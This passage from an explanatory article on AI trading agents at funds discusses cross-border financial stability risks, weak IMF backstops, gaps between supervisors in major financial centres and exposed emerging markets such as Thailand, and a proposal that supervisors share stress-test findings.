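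The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. It has approved credit lines in advance for a few countries with strong finances, such as Mexico. Most others must first agree on a programme of economic policies, which usually takes weeks or longer. Adrian describes the IMF's help with AI as monitoring, assessments of countries' financial systems and training, none of which would provide dollars on the day of a shock.

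### Supervisors in one country, losses in another

Most of the authorities with power over the funds that use agents are in London, New York, Washington and the EU, but many of the countries exposed to those funds' selling are elsewhere. The Bank of England has a legal duty to protect Britain's financial stability, and the FCA has one to protect British markets and consumers. If they tested 100 London funds together and found that the agents would all sell British government bonds, they would have a clear reason to act. They would have much less reason to act if the agents would all sell Thai bonds, unless the losses reached British banks.

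The countries that would bear the losses are often less able to anticipate them. Adrian warns that supervisors with specialist AI skills are scarce, especially in emerging markets. Even an expert supervisor in Bangkok could not demand records from a London hedge fund that has no office in Thailand. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators set up a group for each of the largest international banks, in which the bank's home supervisor shares information with supervisors in the other countries where it operates. A fund that trades a country's bonds from abroad has no such group.

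International bodies cover only part of this gap. Breeden looks to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among large economies, and to the G7 group of rich democracies. In June 2026 the Board consulted on good practice for firms that adopt AI, and G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central banks to discuss AI further. The Board's members include Brazil, India, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey, but not Thailand or Egypt, and its recommendations are not binding. Cecchetti and colleagues consider global coordination essential but particularly difficult in the current political climate.

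As a smaller step, supervisors could share what they learn. If the Bank of England tested how London funds' agents would react to bad news, it could tell Thailand's central bank how many Thai bonds the agents would sell. Thailand could then decide how much to hold in reserves and when to issue its own bonds. Sharing the figure would take the Bank of England little effort, but Thailand has no power to demand it, and the funds would probably object.
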